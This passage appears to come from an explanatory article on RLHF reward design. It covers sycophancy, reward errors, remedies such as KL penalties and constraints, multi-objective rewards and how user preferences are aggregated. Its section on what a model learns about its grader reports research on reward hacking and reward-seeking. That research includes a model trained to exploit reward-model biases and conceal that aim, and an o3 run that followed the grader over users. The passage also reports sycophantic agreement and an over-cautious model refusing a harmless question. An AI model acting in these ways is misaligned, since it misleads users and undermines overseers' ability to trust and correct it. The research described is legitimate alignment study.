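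Agreeing answers can win most comparisons even when the reward favours correction on average. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time on nine pairs in ten, and 1% of the time on the tenth, where it is dangerously wrong. It wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds are $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 = -0.09$, so the reward slightly favours correction, because raters' strong objection to the dangerous answers outweighs their mild preference for agreement elsewhere.

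Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers. That person may share a mistake in the prompt, and would then prefer the answer that repeats it. They haven't tested this, but if it is true, Bai and colleagues' method would worsen sycophancy by having crowdworkers judge replies to their own requests, which otherwise looked like an advantage. Users who press thumbs-up are also rating replies to their own prompts.

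The researchers tested how often rewards favour agreement with a mistaken user. They took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken suggestion or had the user challenge a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

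They then applied best-of-n sampling to a model trained with supervised fine-tuning. Sycophancy rose with the number of samples on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and fell on the others. A corresponding model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned one across the full set of prompts.

So the same amount of optimisation made answers worse on some questions and better on more. The best-of-n result is partly expected, because selecting for a score that favours agreement will usually select agreement. But the researchers had measured the bias towards agreement on a different model's answers, so the result does show that the bias carries over. Their prompts had factual answers, and the share could differ for personal advice, which has no list of correct replies. Sharma and colleagues had run a similar test on an Anthropic preference model and found almost no change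 in the share of disempowering replies, so amplification isn't inevitable there either.

### Reward errors that do no harm

A flawed reward can also lead to a good policy faster than a perfect reward would. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, April 2026) proves this for a simplified setting. The argument depends on the path training takes, which the formula for the ideal solution does not include.

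In the simplest version of the model, policy gradient training pushes each response up or down in proportion to its current probability times how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.62.

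| Reward used in training | Push on the best answer | Push on the mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | $0.01 \times 1.62 = 0.016$ | $0.20 \times 1.42 = 0.284$ |
| Mediocre answer wrongly scored −1 | $0.01 \times 1.98 = 0.020$ | $0.20 \times (-0.02) = -0.004$ |

Under the true reward, the mediocre answer gets a push more than 17 times as strong as the best answer does, so it takes over. The policy's average reward then approaches 0.8, the best answer becomes even rarer, and learning almost stops. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay in reaching the best answer can be arbitrarily long if that answer starts out rare enough. If the mediocre answer is scored too low, the policy moves directly to the best one.

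The mediocre answer has to be better than the policy's average and initially more likely than the best answer. The two answers also can't share too many features, because learning one could then help the model learn the other. In the meal-kit example, the evasive reply that suggested a trial without mentioning the £15 loss could be such a mediocre answer. A reward that gave it no credit would underrate it, but might help the model learn the critical reply sooner.

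Other errors make almost no difference. A wrong score that is still below the policy's average usually does no harm, because the answer won't gain probability. The exception is when the answer was the best one and deserved a high score. An error on a very improbable answer also has little effect for a time. But the bound behind that result weakens exponentially as training continues, so it doesn't rule out harm in a long run from a rare answer with a very high score, such as the charming agreement above.

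The proof assumes one prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a neural network. The researchers also trained four language models of one to three billion parameters with 13 different reward models each, and measured the gain on a separate gold model. The usual test of a reward model is how often it ranks two responses correctly. This test usually predicted the gain better when it ignored mistakes that are harmless according to the theory. The correlation still never reached 0.4, so the theory explains only a small part of what makes a reward useful.

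They also trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two constraints on its answers, such as opening with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for meeting each one could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success taught it both. In some other cases, the model learned both quickly with half credit but failed to learn when only complete success counted.

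Shapira and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this. It compares the reference model with the policy that training is meant to reach, while Shang and colleagues study how quickly training makes progress. Some of a reward's errors help, but a developer can't conclude from this that the reward is safe, because a high score for a bad answer is harmful in both accounts. Even so, the number of errors a reward model makes is a poor predictor of how much damage they will do.

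### Remedies

The KL penalty is the most common remedy, but the evidence that it improves the trade-off is weak. Gao and colleagues found that runs with different penalties had the same gold score at a given divergence. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. Lambert, in contrast, writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on training settings, so the disagreement is unresolved. Even if they are right, a penalty is useful to a developer who knows how strong to make it.

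Stopping early has the same requirement. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests letting the divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but it contains a constant that nobody can observe directly, so in practice a developer has to check several stages of training against a measure that the policy wasn't trained on. That measure must also be able to detect the failure, which OpenAI's A/B tests in April 2025 did not do.

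Collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes addresses the errors that appear when responses move away from the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the possible benefit. In the earlier table, a single reinforcement learning run to a distance of 4 gains 1.23. Four runs of distance 1, each with a new reward model, would gain 1.00 each, or 4.00 in total. This assumes that the distances add up and the coefficients stay the same, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Bai and colleagues produced a better policy with weekly updates, but they didn't measure the effect in this way.

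A developer can score each response with several reward models, known as an ensemble, and trust the scores less when the models disagree. Suppose three models give a padded answer 2.0, 1.8 and 0.1, and a plain one 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1. The average favours the padded answer, but the lowest score favours the plain one. Using the lowest score helps only with mistakes that the models don't share. If all three learned from raters who prefer answers that agree with them, all three will overrate such answers, and even the lowest score will be high. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) lists ensembles among the methods that mitigate over-optimisation, along with constraints and averaging the weights of several models. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and others whose title includes the claim that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

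A constraint sets a limit on some quantity and lets training maximise the reward within it. Han and colleagues' suggestion to count hearts only when the helpfulness score is high is similar in spirit. Shapira and colleagues use a constraint to derive a remedy for sycophancy. They look for the policy closest to the ordinary optimum that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does, and prove that training reaches it if the developer subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

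$$\lambda^* = \max\Big\{0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ for agreeing and correcting answers. In the worked example at $\beta = 0.5$, they are 6.36 and 2.72, so the penalty is about 0.425, and subtracting it brings agreement back from 36.9% to 20%. At $\beta = 2$ no penalty is needed. At $\beta = 0.25$ the penalty must be about 0.93, so one chosen for mild optimisation will be too small for a stronger run.

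The penalty controls how often the model agrees, but not how. In the reference model, charming agreement made up 2% of all answers. After training with the penalty at $\beta = 0.5$, charming agreement makes up about 17% and clumsy agreement only 3%. Users would hear false agreement as often as before, in a form that raters find much more appealing. The penalty also uses the reference model's 20% as the standard, even if that was already too high.

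Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this penalty in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. A developer would need a detector for agreement, including agreement implied by what an answer leaves out, and would have to know which beliefs are false. With enough optimisation, the policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

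### What a model learns about its grader

The curves and formulas so far describe a policy that training moves towards high scores. A capable model may also form beliefs about what its grader rewards, and use them in situations that training never covered. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

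Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model that the company deliberately trained to act on beliefs about what reward models favour. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these biases as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, and further biases that it first learned about during testing. These behaviours were connected only by the model's beliefs about reward models, so it had learned the general aim of pleasing the reward model. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim.

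Three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing its history identified the aim. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. The researchers created the behaviour on purpose, so their work shows that it is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers looked for this behaviour in a model that nobody had trained to show it. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

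A model might act on such beliefs without mentioning them, so the researchers tested their effect by training two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite. The other learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second. If the first uses it in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the model's behaviour followed users' preferences over the grader's.

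They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. The model often followed the grader even against the stated preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership, while gaps between the other authorities stayed small. In a test where the model had to break a promise to finish a task, the late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

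The measure gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. Training an open model to exploit its rewards raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points on one coding style. The model already had a gap of 33 points before that training, so some gap can exist without it. But the o3 run, unusually, had no safety training, and its rewards weren't mainly users' ratings, so its result may not apply to a finished assistant.

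If reward-seeking carries over, correcting a reward may not help as much as the formulas suggest. A model that has learned to give answers its grader rates highly could adapt its answers to the corrected reward but behave differently where it expects no grading. It would also tend to do well on sycophancy tests it recognised, making it harder for a developer to tell whether the correction had worked.

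## Whether one score can serve many users and many goals

An answer usually has to meet several goals, such as being useful, accurate and safe, and users of the same model weigh those goals differently. This makes the gap between a proxy and its target harder to measure than it would be with a single target. Training still requires one number for each response, so both the goals and the users' preferences have to be combined. Developers usually choose how to combine the goals, but they often let the loss function combine the preferences, using a rule that few of them deliberately picked.

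### Sums, transformations and constraints

The usual way to combine goals is a weighted sum. With scores $r_H$ for helpfulness and $r_S$ for harmlessness, the reward is

$$R = w_H\, r_H + w_S\, r_S$$

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, point out two weaknesses. Good scores on other goals can hide a terrible score on one. And a gain on a goal the answer already meets comfortably counts as much as a gain on a goal it fails. Economists model satisfaction differently, since more bread matters enormously to a starving person and very little to a well-fed one. The researchers therefore transform a score before adding it. In the version they chose, the transformation is

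$$T(r) = \begin{cases}\ln(1+r) & \text{if } r > 0\\ 2r & \text{if } r \le 0\end{cases}$$

Zero is the threshold for an acceptable score. Below it, every lost point counts double, and above it, each additional point counts less than the one before. A constraint is stricter, because only answers that meet a minimum for harmlessness are compared on helpfulness.

Suppose a user asks how to lose ten kilos in a month. One answer gives a complete crash diet, and the other gives a slower, safer plan. The scores in this example are invented.

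| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal-weight sum | Sum with harmlessness transformed | Harmlessness must be at least 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash diet | 3 | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Fails |
| Slower plan | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | Passes |

The plain sum selects the crash diet, while the other two methods select the slower plan. If the crash diet scored 4 for helpfulness, the transformation would select it too, but the constraint would still exclude it.

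A developer could also make the slower plan win by raising the weight on harmlessness to 1.5. But that weight applies to every point of harmlessness, needed or not. A refusal full of disclaimers, with 0 for helpfulness and 2.5 for harmlessness, would then score 3.75, more than twice the slower plan's 1.75. Under the transformation, the refusal scores only 1.25 and loses.

The researchers saw this failure in practice. They trained two copies of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on Bai and colleagues' comparisons. One copy was trained with a plain sum of the scores, and the other with the harmlessness score transformed. When a user asked for hot dog toppings, the plain-sum model offered compliments and a smiley, said it was not a doctor, and suggested no toppings.

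A larger Gemma model judged the transformed copy more harmless on about 34% of prompts, less harmless on 11% and no different on 55%. Excluding ties, the transformed copy won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness, which is the win rate the paper reports, and 52% on helpfulness.

The double penalty for bad scores seems to be more useful than the reduced credit for excess harmlessness, at least in a model this small. When the researchers used the reduced credit alone, the model evaded questions so often that it won only 7% of untied comparisons on helpfulness. With the double penalty alone, it won 60% on helpfulness and 65% on harmlessness.

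### A limit on average harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, turned the constraint into a training method. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so that nobody had to trade one off against the other. The researchers trained a reward model $r$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $c$, which predicts harm, on the safety data. With the usual KL penalty, the objective is

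$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the average harm that the developer will tolerate. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to satisfy the limit, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead.

This is a much weaker requirement. If cost is the negative of harmlessness and $\tau$ is 0, a policy can meet it by giving the crash diet a third of the time and the slower plan otherwise. If the model can also give the refusal full of disclaimers, the most helpful policy within the limit (ignoring the KL penalty) gives the crash diet 71% of the time and refuses otherwise, because the very safe refusals offset the dangerous answers.

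The policy is trained to maximise $r - \lambda c$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while average cost exceeds the limit and falls while it is below. Once $\lambda$ settles, the policy is maximising a weighted sum with a fixed weight. The developer chooses how much harm to accept, and training adjusts the weight to reach that level. Many developers will find this easier than guessing a weight, since they can check the amount of harm against examples.

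Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to a seven-billion-parameter model. They report that human evaluators found it more helpful and less harmful, and that the method balanced the two goals better than a fixed weighting did. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Dai and colleagues' method gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit, and replaces that limit with one that should hold with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing its weights.

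### Training one reward model for both goals

Many developers train a single reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, measured the resulting loss of accuracy. They trained 54 reward models on Bai and colleagues' data, some on the helpfulness comparisons, some on the harmlessness comparisons and some on both. The table shows how often each kind of model gave the better of two responses the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

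| Test | Trained for helpfulness | Trained for harmlessness | Trained for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval Hard) | 96% | 16% | 94% |
| Adversarial instructions (four LLMBar sets) | 21–41% | 64–74% | 21–43% |
| Requests a model should refuse (XSTest) | 12% | 99% | 86% |
| Harmless requests with alarming wording (XSTest) | 91% | 6% | 64% |

The adversarial sets in the second row measure helpfulness, but the worse response in each pair is written to look better. Surprisingly, the models trained for harmlessness did far better on these sets than the models trained for helpfulness. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to deceive.

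Another explanation is that the harmlessness-trained models score a response higher when it looks less helpful. They picked the worse response on 62–84% of the ordinary AlpacaEval pairs. A model that marks down polished answers will do well on any test where the polished answer is wrong, whether or not it understands the instruction. On LLMBar's natural pairs, where the wrong answer is not designed to look better, the harmlessness-trained models scored 44%. So the result clearly shows that the helpfulness-trained models favoured polished answers over correct ones, but it is weak evidence that harmlessness training teaches a model to judge responses well.

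The researchers also identified the neurons in the models that mattered most for each goal. These sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models reduced accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests, while switching off the others reduced it by at most 1.2 points. When the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialised model into the mixed one, the two interventions tended to change accuracy in opposite directions on harmlessness tests, but showed almost no such tendency on helpfulness tests.

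All these models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the conflict may partly reflect a lack of capacity. On held-out comparisons of the kind each model was trained on, the mixed SmolLM2 models trailed the average of the specialised ones by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion. The gap did not shrink with size in the GPT-2 models, so it is unclear whether larger models would show the same conflict.

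### When users want different things

Besides having different goals, users may value the same answer differently. Suppose many users ask how to fill in the same tax form, and experienced filers and beginners value two possible answers as follows.

| | Share of users | Value of a brief answer | Value of a detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced filers | 60% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Beginners | 40% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
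| Average | | 0.68 | 0.88 |

The detailed answer is better on average, because it is only slightly worse for experienced filers and much better for beginners. But if all users pick their favourite, 60% choose the brief answer. Training on these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss gives the brief answer a score advantage of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. With $\beta = 0.2$ and a reference model that gives each answer half the time, the optimal policy gives the brief answer 88% of the time.

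*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of loss as distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the trained policy's average value. A policy that always gave the brief answer would have a distortion of $0.88/0.68 \approx 1.29$.

The estimated difference between the answers would be more accurate if users chose less consistently. Suppose each group chooses with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model instead of always picking its favourite. The experienced filers barely care, so they choose the brief answer only 55% of the time, while the beginners choose it 31% of the time. The brief answer now wins 45% of comparisons overall, and the detailed answer leads by 0.18, close to the true difference of 0.20. How often people choose each answer now reflects how much they care, which is lost when they always pick their favourite. Accordingly, *Distortion of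 AI Alignment* finds that assuming probabilistic choices gives much less pessimistic limits than the older assumption that people always pick their favourite.

### Pooled comparisons amount to a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what pooling does in general. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't see, such as the rater's income or the criterion they were applying. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks the possible responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule, and here a response's count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response:

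$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses.

With two responses, the Borda count gives the majority's choice, but with three or more, the result can depend on which other responses are included. Suppose we add a detailed answer with bad formatting to the tax example. Everyone likes it less than the well-formatted one, but beginners still prefer it to the brief answer. The brief answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The well-formatted detailed answer beats the brief one 40% of the time and the badly formatted one 100% of the time, an average of 70%, so it now ranks first even though nobody has changed their mind about the original two answers.

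The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport. If experienced filers claimed to prefer the badly formatted answer to the well-formatted one, the well-formatted answer's average would fall to 40% and the brief answer would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, pooled comparisons rank responses by average value when people's values vary around the average in the same way for every response. The tax example does not meet this condition, because users disagree much more about the brief answer. No algorithm can reliably correct the ranking from such comparisons alone, because different values can produce the same choices. Suppose instead that the 60% value the brief answer at 1.0 and the detailed one at 0.2, while the 40% value them at 0.8 and 1.0. Users would make the same choices as before, but the brief answer would now have the higher average value, 0.92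 to 0.52.

Their example is an assistant for university applicants in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for their studies. Training on pooled comparisons teaches the assistant to leave the grants out, which seriously harms the students who need them. But the researchers also warn that a system that gives great weight to intense preferences can end up serving a few people with extreme ones.

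### Modelling disagreement

One response is to have the reward model estimate how much people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method gives each response a distribution of values instead of a single score. In one version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

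where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $a$'s mean is 1 higher, raters prefer it 76% of the time when both standard deviations are 1, but only 59% of the time when both are 3. A close vote can therefore mean that the responses are about equally good or that people disagree strongly about them, and the model uses the pattern across many comparisons to tell these apart.

The researchers tested this on Bai and colleagues' data, hiding whether each comparison was about helpfulness or harmlessness. They then used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful response, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

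| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution, average value | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution, cautious value | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious value is the 1st percentile of each distribution, which is low whenever some raters would strongly object. Modelling the disagreement helped only when the researchers also used this cautious value. Such caution suits dangerous requests, but applying it to every request would let a small minority block an answer that nearly everyone likes. The experiment mixed two criteria rather than two groups of users, so it is indirect evidence about people like the tax filers.

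### Voting rules, settings and personal rewards

In social choice theory, economists and political theorists have studied other rules for combining preferences. These rules give different results for the tax form.

| Rule | Brief answer | Detailed answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 40% | Brief |
| Highest average value | 0.68 | 0.88 | Detailed |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 0.2 | 0.8 | Detailed |

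Of the three rules, only the majority rule can be applied with ordinary comparison data, because the other two depend on how much each group gains or loses. To use either of those, a developer would have to collect ratings on a common scale and then decide whether one person's 0.8 means the same as another's.

The developer can ask each user whether they want a short answer or a full one, instead of choosing one for everyone. If everyone then gets their favourite, the average value rises from 0.88 to 1.0, so asking is worthwhile as long as the inconvenience lowers a user's value by less than 0.12. A setting that users choose once and keep would reduce that inconvenience. SteerLM's adjustable attributes allow this kind of control. It works best for things that people can judge about themselves, but the study of writing assistants showed that they misjudge some of their own priorities.

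A personal reward model predicts what a particular user would prefer, so the user doesn't have to say. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports that its seven-billion-parameter model picked the response that fitted the person 93.8% and 94.6% of the time on two test sets. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that general-purpose reward models fell well short on preferences specific to a user. *PersRM-R1* found that larger models consistently did better, but in *Personalized RewardBench* the 20-billion-parameter version of one reward model did worse than the seven-billion-parameter version on all three topics, scoring 67% against 75% on society and culture, for example. The tests differ, so a high score on one is little evidence of how well a model would predict users' preferences in general.

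### Personalisation and flattery

A model can use information about a user's preferences to tell the user what they want to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested this by placing a matching user profile directly before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models tested, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. A smaller increase remained when 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the question. Conversation that revealed the user's character without any profile raised agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points.

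*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that models agreed more when they had a memory profile of the user. But profiles did not have this effect on Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it built them poorly, and user context did not make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic. *OP-Bench* (2026) distinguishes three forms of the problem: a personalised model may accept a user's factual error, confirm a memory of an earlier conversation that never happened, or endorse an exaggerated claim about values.

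These studies gave models information about the user when the models answered, but did not train them on personal rewards. Such training could make the problem worse. When developers pool ratings from many people, some individual mistakes cancel out, but a reward model fitted to one person's approval learns that person's mistakes along with their tastes.

Supporters of personalisation can reply that it doesn't have to mean agreement. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* suggests that in a political discussion a model can recognise the user's views and still introduce others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* recommends that developers filter or leave out the user's profile when a question calls for correction or disagreement. A similar division could work in training, with a personal reward for length, tone and assumed knowledge, and a common one for accuracy.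 The beginner would get a longer explanation of the tax form than the experienced filer, but both would get the same figures. The division is harder to apply to advice, because a user's values rightly affect which answer is best.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

All these methods try to satisfy preferences, and differ only in whose preferences they satisfy and how. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target. In the mathematical sense, a preference is only an ordering of two options. It leaves out the reasons for the ordering, so it gives little guidance about new options. People construct their preferences from values such as health, honesty or beauty, and may weigh these values differently in another context.

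Some values may not share a scale. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. If they were equally good, an extra £100 for moving would make the person prefer to move, but for many people it wouldn't. A numerical reward can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

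Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training assistants to meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant helps someone facing a hard choice understand it, without pretending to know which option is better. They add that RLHF already partly works this way. InstructGPT's raters judged whether a response was good of its kind, for example whether it followed the instructions, rather than saying what they personally wanted. On this view, the raters' choices are evidence about a standard and are not themselves the goal.

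The best-known argument for aggregating preferences, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also set out, is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the standard consistency conditions for choices under risk, that the AI system's preferences do too, and that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then it must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities:

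$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\, U_i(x)$$

Here $U_i(x)$ is person $i$'s utility from outcome $x$, and $w_i$ is the weight that person gets. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, because someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should consider each equally likely.

The theorem supports adding up how much people benefit, but pooled comparisons don't do that. With equal weights, the detailed tax answer has the higher total, yet users' pooled choices favoured the brief one. So a defender of preferences also has good reason to object to standard RLHF. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the theorem itself. They argue that real preferences are often incomplete, which violates its first assumption, and that comparing benefits between people already requires a value judgement.

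Defenders can also appeal to informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. They can then answer the complaint that people choose badly because they are misinformed. The appeal works less well when someone's values change for reasons other than learning or reflection, because then neither the earlier nor the later preferences are better informed.

The two sides disagree less in practice than in theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing mathematics homework, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. Their objection applies mainly to a general assistant that helps someone for years. Preferences still have an advantage there, because someone has to set a standard for good assistance, and what users say they want is a check on developers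 who would otherwise set it alone.

### Who sets the weights

In published research, researchers set most of the numbers that balance one goal against another. Meta's team fixed the weights on helpfulness and safety and tried three weights for heart reactions. Safe RLHF lets whoever runs the training choose how much harm to tolerate on average. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o describes several kinds of reward but doesn't give their weights. The weight each person gets is usually accidental. Pooled training counts every comparison equally, so a rater who supplies 1,000 comparisons has 100 times the influence of one who supplies ten.

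Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried a small set of values for the threshold, the penalty and the discount, and kept the combination with the highest average of the win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness, weighted equally. On the final test, the chosen version averaged 63.5%, and the version without the discount on excess harmlessness averaged 62.5%. If the researchers had judged by these test results and given helpfulness 56% of the weight instead of 50%, the version without the discount would have won.
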